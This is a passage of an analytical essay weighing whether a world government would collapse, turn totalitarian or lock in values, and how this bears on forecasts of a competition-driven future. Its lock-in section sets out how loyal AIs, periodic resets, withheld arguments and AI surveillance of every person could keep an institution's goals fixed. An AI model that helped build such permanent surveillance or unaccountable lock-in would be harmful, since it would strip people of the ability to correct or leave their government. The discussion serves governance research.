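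But to prevent an evolutionary future, the government would have to notice new practices, judge which of them would spread against nearly everyone's wishes, and catch people who broke the rules anywhere in the world. If its charter listed the practices it could ban, competition would move to others, as naval competition moved from battleships to cruisers in the 1920s. If it could add to the list whenever it liked, the charter would do little to limit its power. Requiring three-quarters of its regions to consent to each new ban would make abuse harder but give the practice time to spread.

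Federal constitutions divide power between a central government and regional ones. Somin thinks this might help, but he points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. Politicians often defend regional powers only when it suits them. He still credits federalism with keeping many countries less centralised than they would otherwise be. A slow loss of regional power may be tolerable over two centuries, but a world government might have to last for thousands of years.

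A federation could also let its regions compete. One participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government* imagined a coordinating body over smaller states that compete fiercely in economics, culture and athletics. Citizens could compare schools or hospitals, then copy the best ones or move near them. Such comparisons would not reveal a mistake in the global rules, because every region would suffer from it equally. The government could exempt a few regions as an experiment, but they might gain the advantage the rule was meant to deny everyone.

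World leaders would be tempted to interfere with the regions for the same reasons that, according to Hanson, chief executives interfere with their divisions. The regions would therefore need some way to resist. Courts and a regional veto might be enough while everyone obeyed the constitution. Regional armies strong enough to defy the world government would offer better protection, but the government would then have lost its monopoly on force and might be unable to stop a region from leaving.

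Periodic reform could deal with tangled rules, as Justinian's did. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. Forethought's proposal to make new global arrangements temporary would force people to reconsider them, but each deadline would give dissatisfied members a chance to let the government lapse. If a world government's charter came up for renewal every 50 years and had a 95% chance of passing each time, the government would have only a 36% chance of surviving twenty renewals. Letting individual laws and agencies expire while the government stayed in place would be safer.

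Hanson advises people who want a world government not to hurry. He expects the first attempt to promise too much and leave people visibly worse off, after which many would vow never to try again. A later attempt, with better methods of government, would have a better chance of lasting. This advice is sensible if people have plenty of time, but waiting would also carry risks if competition among digital minds could change what people value within a few decades.

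### What happens after a collapse

If a world government would be likely to collapse, that is a reason not to rely on one, but it also makes an evolutionary future more likely. Independent powers would probably replace the government, leaving only Assadi's other two safeguards, strong coordination and strong defences. So anyone who was counting on a world government, but is persuaded by Hanson that it would decay and collapse, should take Assadi's forecast more seriously. Competition could return even before the government formally ended, once officials could no longer detect or punish people who ignored its bans.

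Hanson warned in *Directed Culture Trials* (2026) that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Outsiders like those in the earlier growth model need about 460 years of competition to reach half the world's wealth. If each world government lasted 300 years and was followed by 200 years of competition, they would reach that share during the third period of competition, unless the governments in between had reversed their gains.

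A failed world government might leave people worse off than if they had never formed one. Its regions would have relied on it to settle disputes, so they might have no treaties or defences of their own when it fell. If they also vowed never to form another, they would rule out one of Assadi's three ways to avoid an evolutionary future.

The government might still have done some lasting good. In 300 years it could have helped its regions build reliable defences, or make agreements that they could enforce without it. Some valuable habits might also survive on their own. Hanson fears that truth-seeking would not survive a return to harsher competition. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* replies that truth-seeking may be useful enough to last, and that people have traditionally built monasteries to protect such things.

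A world government could decay without collapsing. Hanson also worries that it could preserve itself even while doing harm, because it would have no outside enemies. Even a wasteful and rigid government would keep competition from deciding the future, as long as it could still enforce its bans.

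## What if a world government were competent and lasting?

If a world government collapsed, competition could again decide the future. A lasting one could prevent that and still leave people badly off, because a chosen future need not be good.

Permanence also makes mistakes more harmful, because people can't leave a world government for a better one. If the government has a 10% chance of correcting a mistake in any century, the mistake lasts about a thousand years on average. If the government has made its laws impossible to change, the mistake lasts as long as the government does.

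### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant warned of a tyrannical world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he predicted that laws would lose their force as a government's territory grew, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush the seeds of goodness and finally lapse into anarchy. He was criticizing a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs all the others. He favored a world republic of free and equal citizens in principle, but thought it unattainable in existing conditions and proposed a voluntary federation of republics instead.

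Kant expected a despotic world government to collapse into anarchy eventually, because a distant ruler could not enforce the laws everywhere. That was reasonable when an order from Europe took months to reach Asia. Distance matters much less now, so such a despotism might never collapse.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan developed this possibility in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, police terror, and control of the economy and the press. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky.

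Only military defeat removed the Nazis, who faced no serious opposition at home once Hitler was dictator. The Soviet and Chinese regimes struggled to preserve their systems after leaders died. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of its slave labourers. The hard-liners who replaced him did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 they were running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping began dismantling Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death in 1976.

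Caplan concludes that these systems changed because new leaders were no longer willing to do what was needed to keep them. He argues that the systems' poor performance doesn't explain their collapse, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

The new leaders lost faith largely because they could see other countries. Senior officials were the people most likely to travel, and they found that foreigners were richer and happier. A totalitarian state can prevent such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow new ideas and falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, until they may eventually be able to overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

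A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no freer country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might make the government more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid every change that threatens the regime".

New technology could also solve the problem of succession. Caplan suggests that a regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to screen secret sceptics out of the party, or extend its leader's life indefinitely. He thinks better surveillance of ordinary citizens would matter less, since the later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year.

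This explanation fits the cases well, but there are very few of them. Caplan says that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation. He also says that people who fear their rulers don't tell them bad news, which might bring down even a regime without rivals. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government would have no invaders, but it could overlook a famine or an epidemic in the same way.

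### How likely is a totalitarian world?

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also said how a few assumptions would change his estimate.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
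| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He calls these figures guesses, but they make his view easier to examine. If a single world state would bring a 25% chance of this disaster, his overall estimate of 5% implies at most a 20% chance that such a state forms. Yet in the same chapter he says a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. Unless he meant a loose government that left its members independent, his overall estimate should have been higher. If a single state had a 60% chance of forming, for example, the overall estimate would be at least 15%.

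In correspondence that Caplan describes in a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, so the danger is what it might turn into later, when no free countries would remain outside it. He doubted that anyone could use a technological breakthrough to subjugate the world, because modern communications would spread the discovery too quickly.

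MacAskill is much less confident about that. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, he suggests that whoever controls the first superintelligent AI might gradually become something like a world government. They would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and its labour might soon make up more than 99% of the economy. If he is right, the rules of a company or research project might serve as that government's first constitution.

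In 2008, Caplan repeated his 5% estimate on the economics site Econlib and warned that people who want a world government to handle global catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for a greater danger. In the chapter, he accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he thinks people tend to exaggerate the need for drastic action.

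### Contented decline

Unlike the cruel world state Caplan describes, the one Hanson worries about in *Beware Competent World Govt* might please its citizens and still lead them to extinction. He had long feared that a world government might rot, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. These dangers seemed remote while no form of government could manage a whole world for long, but futarchy might be able to.

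In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies would raise it, so that voting decides questions of value and betting decides questions of fact. If traders expected the measure to reach 104 with a new tax and 101 without it, the government would adopt the tax. It would cancel the bets about what would happen without the tax and settle the others after measuring welfare. Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, argues that speculative markets excel at combining what different people know, which democracies often fail to do.

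A futarchy's policies depend almost entirely on the measure used to judge them. Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself as long as possible while pleasing its residents. An independent space settlement might one day become a rival, so traders would expect a ban on such settlements to help the government survive. The government would accept small families if residents liked them, because people who are never born can't be dissatisfied. At 1.5 children per couple, each generation would be a quarter smaller than the one before. A population of 8 billion would fall to about 450 million after ten generations and to about 4,500 after fifty.

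Traders might object before it got that far, because a government that needs soldiers and engineers can't survive without people. Their trades would then raise the expected value of policies that encouraged births. But if machines could run and defend the government, this goal would give it no reason to keep the population up. Hanson's scenario is therefore more plausible in a highly automated world.

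A government with a different goal might do very well. Hanson thinks a large regional futarchy devoted to a long-term aim incompatible with collapse might be what people need to reach the stars. It would be difficult to agree on a measure that will still make sense centuries later. The economist Tyler Cowen also doubts that values can be separated from beliefs as easily as futarchy requires. For instance, whether a shrinking population is a problem depends partly on what people value and partly on what they expect to happen.

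In his Overcoming Bias post "Dangers of Competent Governance", Hanson judges a system of government by whether people like it, whether it solves the problems they give it, and whether their society survives and multiplies. The contented, shrinking world would do well on the first two but fail the third. He expects stronger government to make societies vary more in how well they survive and multiply.

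Suppose, as a rough illustration, that weak governments can make their populations grow or shrink by 0.1% a year, and strong ones by 1%. Over 200 years, a weak government with bad goals loses 18% of its people, while a strong one loses 87%. A strong government with good goals ends up with more than seven times as many people as it started with. If half the world's countries had strong governments with good goals and half had strong governments with bad ones, the total population would still grow to almost four times its original size. Under a single world government, the outcome for everyone would depend on whether that one government's goals were good.

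### How AI could preserve a government's goals

Hanson's government would still have to keep its goal for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this feasible. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human. Its argument starts with an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create, and it has four steps.

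1. **Record the goals.** Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology, because writing preserves too little of what they thought. An institution could instead store an entire AI mind, or perhaps an emulated human one, and consult it about each new case. It could keep many copies and correct damaged ones by comparing them with the rest. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of getting a particular detail wrong, a majority of three copies would get it wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million times.
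2. **Give the work to AIs that share those goals.** The AIs would only need to be about as capable as people. They could also be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could forbid others to build more competitive ones.
3. **Stop the goals from drifting.** AIs have to learn about the world, and learning might change what they want. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise them, or start up the original mind to judge hard cases. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, it could prevent them from hearing it.
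4. **Prevent disruption.** Copies in many places would survive any local disaster. Loyal AIs could outnumber everyone else and watch for people who tried to build weapons of mass destruction, set up a rival power or leave for unclaimed parts of space.

The last step might be expensive at first. The three authors estimate that hardware roughly equal to a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, assigning one AI to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about seven times the world's annual output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the same surveillance would cost less than 1% of that output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

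They say that with all four steps in place, the institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are more confident about storing goals and preventing disruption than about building loyal AIs and stopping drift, because they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They also mention cyberattacks, which might do more damage to a highly centralised world. Alien civilisations could overthrow the institution, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. All institutions willing to think hard about philosophy might also reach similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to do so could keep whatever values they liked.

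Finnveden and his colleagues argue that lock-in would be possible, not that it is likely. They define it broadly, as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. This can happen even if much else keeps changing. For example, a world government might change its laws every year but never again give power to anyone outside one family.

### MacAskill's case and its critics

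MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely to begin this century. He thinks AI could enforce a constitution and, in effect, let later generations ask its drafters what they meant. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who sincerely approve of them, which would make secret police unnecessary.

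MacAskill doesn't think a government would need all this technology on its first day. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. But doubling the length of each period wouldn't make a government permanent unless its risk of falling also shrank from one period to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have only a 35% chance of lasting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

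Ending ageing might prolong dictators' rule less than one would expect. Finnveden and his colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, evidently because most lose power in other ways. But Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and they are closer to the rulers Caplan has in mind.

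MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes his claims that society is malleable now and that history tends to go from flexible to rigid. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson agrees with most of the book but focuses his disagreement on lock-in.

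The obvious objection is that no values or institutions have ever stayed fixed for close to a million years. MacAskill replies that a spinning roulette wheel is also unpredictable until the ball settles. The comparison works if the forces that change society will die down. He thinks they will, because people may stop dying, important inventions will become rarer and a dominant power will have no rivals. Those are good reasons to expect less change, but nobody knows whether the remaining change would be small enough for values and institutions to last that long.

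### Limits and second chances

One possible safeguard is a constitution. When Caplan posted a summary of his chapter on Econlib (2005), two readers argued about whether a constitution could restrain a world government. One said that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. The other replied that balanced institutions would at least slow a would-be dictator, who would also have no foreign enemy to justify seizing extra powers. The point about foreign enemies is a good one, but dictators can find enemies at home, as Stalin did in the Great Terror, which killed about a million people, mostly Soviet citizens.

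AIs that could enforce a dictator's wishes could also enforce elections and individual rights. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution might resist every kind of change except a few that people approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. But elections protect people only if rulers can't decide what voters will want. A constitution would therefore need to limit how far a government may design its citizens, and to distinguish such design from ordinary education.

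Deudney, who favours joint controls on nuclear weapons, would avoid a hierarchical world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks states could restrain one another and so reduce the dangers of anarchy without risking despotism. There would be no central government to seize, but the restraints would stop only the practices they covered.

People could also put off decisions they can't take back. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued that making today's best guesses permanent might lock in errors that nobody can see yet. Thomas Jefferson had a similar worry about constitutions, and thought each one should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought suggests that laws affecting AI might instead expire after a certain amount of computing, since a society of fast digital minds could change enormously in a single year.

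An expiry date is useful only if someone can enforce it. A temporary world government would hold all legitimate force, and could use its first term to make itself permanent. One safeguard would be to train military AIs to stop obeying the government once its mandate expires. MacAskill makes the related suggestions that AIs should follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that armies should get their AIs from several suppliers. These measures would have to be in place before the government took office.

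A government can lift a ban on settling other stars, but it can't easily recall ships that have already left. That is a reason to wait before sending them. But a ban might never end, even if it would be easy to lift, as Hanson's shrinking world illustrates.

### Is the world already locked in?

Defenders of world government sometimes reply that the world is already locked in, because competition between states is itself very hard to escape. A country that stops competing risks conquest, so each one keeps building weapons that all of them would be safer without. A stronger international power could guarantee everyone's security, but powerful countries won't give up their power to create one. Countries have changed their values over time, yet they still treat one another as rivals. If this is right, avoiding a world government would leave the future locked into competition between states.

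The reply is right that the present system isn't neutral, but it probably overstates how fixed that system is. Caplan notes that after centuries of quarrelling, the peoples of Western and Central Europe have moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without anyone conquering them. Empires, democracies and communist states have also all existed under rivalry, so it is compatible with very different values. By Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, the present system is weak lock-in at most, because it leaves many long-run outcomes possible.

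State competition could become permanent in a stronger sense, with the same few powers holding their territory forever. MacAskill argues that this might happen if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way. If star systems were easy to defend and belonged to whoever reached them first, the powers that led the early settlement of space might control nearly everything afterwards. Their rulers could use AI to make their own laws permanent, even without a world government. Keeping several governments therefore wouldn't rule out lock-in, but it would give people more than one chance of getting a good government.

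### Decay or permanence?

A world government can't both collapse and last forever, so critics who fear both outcomes have to divide the probability between them. If there is a 70% chance that it will fall within a thousand years, there can't be more than a 30% chance that it will bring a thousand years of tyranny. Critics can reasonably worry about both, but they should weight each by its probability.

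A government can decay without collapsing, so institutional rot doesn't rule out a permanent world government. Kant's prediction that a world government would lose control does conflict with Caplan's.

Having no rivals protects a world government but also lets its mistakes build up, so the lack of rivals alone doesn't settle whether the government would lose control or last permanently. It is more likely to lose control if it depends on human officials who can lose faith, if its rulers punish people for reporting problems, and if inventions keep giving outsiders new ways to resist. It is more likely to last permanently if loyal AIs can do the work of soldiers and officials, if the AIs' goals stay the same as they learn, and if technology eventually stops changing.

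When the government is founded may therefore matter a great deal. Suppose it has a 0.4% risk of collapsing each year while human officials run it, but becomes almost impossible to remove once reliable AIs replace them. If the AIs replace them after 50 years, the government has an 82% chance of surviving until then. If it takes 200 years, the chance is 45%. A world government founded shortly before such AIs arrived would have less time to collapse, but its citizens would have less time to find out whether they wanted to keep it.

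## How much does the forecast depend on world government?

Two people can agree that a world government has a 50% chance of forming and still make very different forecasts, if one expects it to restrain competition and the other expects it to collapse. Assadi's calculation doesn't depend on which of them is right, because he counts only the worlds in which no world government forms.

### Assadi's lower bound

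Assadi multiplies three probabilities to get a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government)
× P(no strong coordination, given no world government)
× P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Someone who puts the first at 50% and the others at 80% each gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%.

The result is a minimum because it includes only the worlds where no safeguard ever arises. A world government might also form and then fail, or a treaty might lapse, and the chance of an evolutionary future in those worlds adds to the total. Assadi calls the absence of each safeguard an INUS condition, a term from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Each absence is a necessary part of a combination that is enough to produce an evolutionary future, but other combinations could produce one too.

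The probabilities have to be conditional because the same facts may affect all three safeguards. Forethought gives the example of AGI, which could make one power dominant, enforce treaties between countries indefinitely, or speed up the settlement of star systems that are easy to defend. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be this useful. If it does, each safeguard has a 90% chance of arising, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance overall, and treating the three as independent would give a 12.5% chance that all of them are missing. The correct figure is 36.5%, because a world that lacks one safeguard probably has less useful AI and so lacks the others too.

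The conditional figure could also be lower than the simple product. Strong defences make conquest harder, so if nobody has united the world, that may be partly because defence is strong.

All of this assumes that civilisation survives the near future. Assadi has to set extinction aside because many of its causes are also collective action problems, so almost any catastrophe could otherwise count as an evolutionary future. For example, nuclear powers would be safer if they all disarmed, and every country would benefit from an asteroid defence but would rather another country paid for it. To get an overall probability, he multiplies the forecast by the chance that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. With a 20% chance of one of those disasters, a forecast of 50% becomes 40%. Cutting the chance of disaster to 10% would raise the overall probability to 45%, but that is hardly a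 reason to avoid reducing the risk.

Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss an evolutionary future. Under the formula alone, it takes less than one might expect. Someone who is 79% sure at each step that the next safeguard would arise gets a minimum probability of an evolutionary future below 1%. But to dismiss that future, they must also believe that the safeguards would work.

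Assadi told Hear This Idea that his own minimum was about one tenth. The interviewer was surprised and said he could imagine seeing an evolutionary future as the default. Assadi replied that this view might assume that "the world government will just mess up", which he found plausible but didn't know how to evaluate.

### Adding the chance that a world government fails

Assadi gives no formula for this, but a simple extension of his shows how much it matters. Let g be the chance that a world government forms, f the chance of an evolutionary future if one does, and u the chance if one doesn't. The total is then

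g × f + (1 − g) × u.

The table shows the total chance of an evolutionary future for an illustrative u of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which uses the same figures for coordination and defence as before.

| Chance that a world government forms (g) | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.64 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| 50% | 32% | 57% | 64% | 77% |
| 80% | 13% | 53% | 64% | 85% |

If there is a 50% chance of a world government and that government always prevents an evolutionary future, the total probability of an evolutionary future is 32%, the same as the minimum from Assadi's formula. The total rises to 57% if the government has a 50% chance of failing to prevent it, and to 77% if it has a 90% chance of failing.

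A world government lowers the risk of an evolutionary future when f is below u, raises it when f is above u, and has no effect on it when the two are equal.

For someone with middling views, how a world government would behave matters much more than whether it forms. If f is 0.5, raising g, the chance that one forms, from 0 to 1 lowers the total only from 64% to 50%. But if g is 0.5, raising f from 0 to 1 raises the total from 32% to 82%. Only people who think a world government is very unlikely can mostly ignore how it would behave.

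The same arithmetic applies to Assadi's figure of 10%. Anyone who accepts it but thinks an evolutionary future more likely than not must assign at least another 40 percentage points to worlds where some safeguard arose and then failed. If they give a world government a 60% chance of forming and expect other safeguards to work, they must think a world government would fail about two times out of three.

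Even a world government that will probably collapse can lower the chance of an evolutionary future. Suppose it has a 70% chance of collapsing, a collapse leaves people with the same chances as if it had never formed, and a government that survives fails to restrain competition 10% of the time. Then f is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.48, which is below u. If collapse were certain, f would rise only to 0.64, which equals u. For f to exceed u, a collapse has to leave people less able to protect themselves than before, perhaps because they had neglected their own treaties and defences. If the chance of an evolutionary future after a collapse were 90%, f would be 0.66, slightly above u.

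Critics of world government should also be equally sceptical of the alternatives. The figure of 0.64 for u assumes that strong coordination and strong defences always succeed once they exist. If they failed half the time, u would be 0.82. A world government with an f of 0.7 would increase the risk if u were 0.64 but reduce it if u were 0.82.

Assadi measures a problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would reduce the risk. If a campaign for world government raised g by 10 percentage points, the total would fall by 6.4 points at f = 0 and by 1.4 points at f = 0.5, but rise by 2.6 points at f = 0.9. He suspects tractability is low anyway. People who worry most about competition tend to think leaders have little control over history, and if they are right, a deliberate effort to change its course probably won't achieve much.

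### What a world government would have to do

A low f depends on the government covering everyone, lasting, being able to enforce its rules, and choosing to restrain competition. Someone who is 90% confident of each, given the ones before it, should be 66% confident of all four. If any failure would let competition decide the future, f would be 34%. At 80% confidence in each, f would be 59%. These values of f are somewhat too high, because treaties or strong defences might still help if the government failed.

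Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining a world government voluntarily than all of them, and a few holdouts might be enough to keep competition going. Space would make this harder. On Hear This Idea, he said a world government could keep the most single-minded settlers from ending up with everything by limiting how much space anyone may claim, taxing the claims, and taking them back from people who didn't pay. But he added that a government on Earth wouldn't automatically be able to police space, and he had little idea how it would. A tax collector sent to a star 100 light-years away would take more than a century to get there. Lukas Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem would also start again each time one planet's civilisation met another's.

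The evidence on old states suggests that a world government would be unlikely to last a thousand years, while the arguments about AI suggest that it might last for millions. It may not need to be permanent, because a brief return of competition wouldn't necessarily decide the future. Assadi says that anyone who multiplies these probabilities should count only evolutionary futures that people can't reverse. If a world government collapsed and a new one undid the effects of competition two centuries later, the years in between wouldn't count.

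A government also has to control its own members and officials. The interviewer brought up Ostrom's point that if people agree to monitor one another, someone has to make sure they do, and someone has to monitor the enforcers. Creating a government doesn't solve this problem, because the government has to keep its own promises too.

Voting rules could revive competition within a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses how the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government run by a coalition of countries. If every citizen had one vote, a country could gain power by producing more citizens, which would be quick and easy if they were digital. A country with 5% of the votes whose population doubled every month, while the others stayed the same size, would have a majority in less than five months. The other members would have to copy their own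 citizens just as fast or lose influence. Fixed voting shares would prevent this, though they might eventually bear little relation to each country's population.

A world government would provide the coordination needed to restrain competition, but it might lack the foresight and concern for the distant future that Owen and Raymond also think necessary. *The choice transition* notes that a singleton need not care about distant outcomes at all, and might then slowly give up control. An elected government might do this without ever deciding to. If a practice is profitable now and its worst effects are 300 years away, each set of leaders has a reason to leave banning it to the next.

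### Governing badly and losing control

People who say that a world government would probably fail may have very different failures in mind. It helps to distinguish three outcomes:

- **Chosen and good.** The government restrains competition and uses its power well.
- **Chosen and bad.** The government stays in control but pursues bad goals, or governs poorly.
- **Unchosen.** Competition decides the future, whether or not a government still exists on paper.

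Only an unchosen outcome counts towards f, so two people who both say there is a 90% chance that a world government would "mess up" can reach very different forecasts. Suppose one means that it would waste money, stifle new ideas and treat people badly while still enforcing its bans. That person's f might be 0, which gives a total of 32% if g is 0.5 and u is 0.64. Suppose the other means that it would fall apart and leave rival powers competing with no safeguards. That person's f is 0.9, which gives a total of 77% with the same g and u.

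Mismanagement counts as a chosen, bad outcome unless it restores competition. A government that runs terrible hospitals for a thousand years hasn't produced an evolutionary future. Its failure is "chosen" in that those in charge could have acted differently without falling behind a rival, though the word is awkward for a blunder nobody wanted. But if a government's inspectors take bribes to ignore a banned practice, and the practice spreads until everybody has to adopt it, the result may be an evolutionary future.

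A tyranny can also be hard to classify. On Hear This Idea, Assadi said that a totalitarian regime might survive only because its subjects can't coordinate a rebellion, and that one could call this a kind of evolutionary future. If the rulers want the regime to continue, it is still a chosen future by his usual test of what the dominant actors would have agreed to. The case is different if the rulers would also like the regime to end but each is afraid to say so first, because then their rivalry sustains a regime that nobody in power wants.

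A chosen future can be worse than the alternative even if the government does what its founders intended. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which Assadi wrote with MacAskill, describes a world where terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make society less diverse and more authoritarian, permanently reducing the value of the future by 5%. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the future's expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Competition doesn't decide the future in this example, so f could be 0 even though people would be better off without the government.

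### How far to trust the numbers

The formula assumes that competition either decides the future or doesn't, but it may decide only part of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that groups with different values might divide up the resources of space. If a government controlled 70% of settled space and ruthless settlers competed for the rest, it isn't clear whether competition would have decided the future. A forecaster could estimate the share of the future that competition controls instead of the probability that it controls everything, but the share would be harder to define and no easier to predict.

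The values of g and f also depend on how world government is defined. If a ship full of settlers escapes the government's control, the government no longer covers all of civilisation, so strictly it is no longer a world government, even though nothing has changed on Earth. Counting only governments that keep control of everyone therefore gives a lower g and a lower f than counting any government that covers everyone when it is founded. Either definition is fine, but combining a g based on one with an f based on the other gives a meaningless total.

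Rules that people chose long ago raise a similar problem. Owen and Raymond say that people chose some of the forces shaping the world today but can no longer easily change them, and that these forces may now operate in circumstances nobody foresaw. For example, a world government might give every settlement permanent control of its own star to keep the peace. Centuries later, that right could protect settlements that copy tireless workers as fast as they can, a result hardly anyone would have chosen.

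How a world government forms may also affect how well it works. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first AGI project is more likely to end up governing the world if AI progress is fast, lasts a long time and depends little on outsiders. A government formed this way might already have the means to enforce its rules, whereas one formed by treaty might be much looser.

Suppose each of these routes has a 25% chance, with f at 0.1 for the AI project and 0.7 for the treaty. If u is 0.64, the total is 52%. If the AI route then proved impossible, g would fall from a half to a third, and f would rise from its average of 0.4 to 0.7, making the total 66%. A forecaster who changed g but forgot to change f would get only 56%.

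The inputs are also little better than guesses. Assadi called the multiplication "kind of goofy" and said he didn't have a very strong view on the likelihood. If g could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, f from 0.1 to 0.9 and u from 0.4 to 0.9, the total could be from 16% to 90%. The formula is more useful for finding out why two people disagree. If their values of g and u are close but their values of f are far apart, their disagreement comes mainly from f, and they don't need to argue about whether a world government will form.

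Finally, the absence of all three safeguards may not guarantee an evolutionary future. If it led to one only 90% of the time, the minimum in the example would fall from 32% to 29%, so a small doubt on this point changes little. *Beyond Existential Risk* seems to raise a larger doubt. It argues that evolutionary forces are unlikely to make one kind of society inevitable, partly because future people will probably understand those forces and can coordinate against them. But reliable coordination is already one of Assadi's safeguards, so the point about coordination is mainly a reason to expect people to achieve that safeguard. And even if no one kind of society is inevitable, competition could still lead to many different societies that nobody would have chosen.

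A more serious difficulty is that the formula treats each safeguard as either existing or not, while the future may be very long. People might have a world government for 500 years, then a reliable treaty for another 500, and then defences strong enough to make both unnecessary. Competition might never have time to decide anything, even though no single arrangement lasted the whole time. Or each safeguard might exist at some point, but with centuries of competition in between. A forecast therefore has to consider how long the gaps would last, as well as whether each safeguard ever appears.

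## Is a competitive future worse than a governed one?

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to want a world government, because they may value the outcomes differently. Suppose both think a world government would have a 50% chance of leading to a good chosen future, a 20% chance of leading to a bad one and a 30% chance of failing to restrain competition. Without a world government, they see a 64% chance that competition decides the future and a 36% chance that people choose a good one. Give the good chosen future a value of 100, the bad one 0 and the future decided by competition V. The expected value is then 50 + 0.3V with a world government and 36 + 0.64V without one.

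The totals are equal when V is about 41. A person should favour the world government if they put V below that, and prefer not to have one if they put it above. At a V of 10, the world government leads by 53 to 42, while at 80 it trails by 74 to 87. V depends partly on facts, such as whether the inhabitants of an evolutionary future would suffer, and partly on what a person counts as good.

### Value erosion

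Dafoe set out the idea of value erosion in unpublished notes from 2019. Assadi asks whether it could be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, which covers anything that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A future could fall drastically short of its potential and still be pleasant to live in. Assadi's argument is conditional:

1. Suppose the best possible futures are far better than merely good ones.
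2. Suppose also that what spreads under competition is only imperfectly correlated with what is good.
3. Then a future that competition decides could permanently lose most of the value that was possible.

He supports the first premise by pointing to the enormous range of possible populations and qualities of life. For the second, he says that fitness and goodness are different properties, and that it would be strange to assume without argument that they always go together. He leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

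A rough model shows how much each premise matters. It assumes 1,000 possible futures whose fitness and goodness both follow bell curves, with competition selecting the fittest. The table gives the fittest future's typical value as a share of the best future's value.

| Correlation between fitness and goodness | Each standard deviation makes a future 10 times better | Each standard deviation makes a future 10% better |
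|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 86% |
| None | Less than 0.1% | 73% |

Competition can't do much harm of this kind unless futures differ by more than a little in value. If they differ enormously, competition loses most of the possible value even when competitiveness and value are strongly correlated.

Population size is an awkward example for Assadi, because competition tends to produce large populations. Agents obsessed with expansion would fill as much of space as they could. Most of the loss would therefore have to come from those beings having worse lives or feeling nothing at all.

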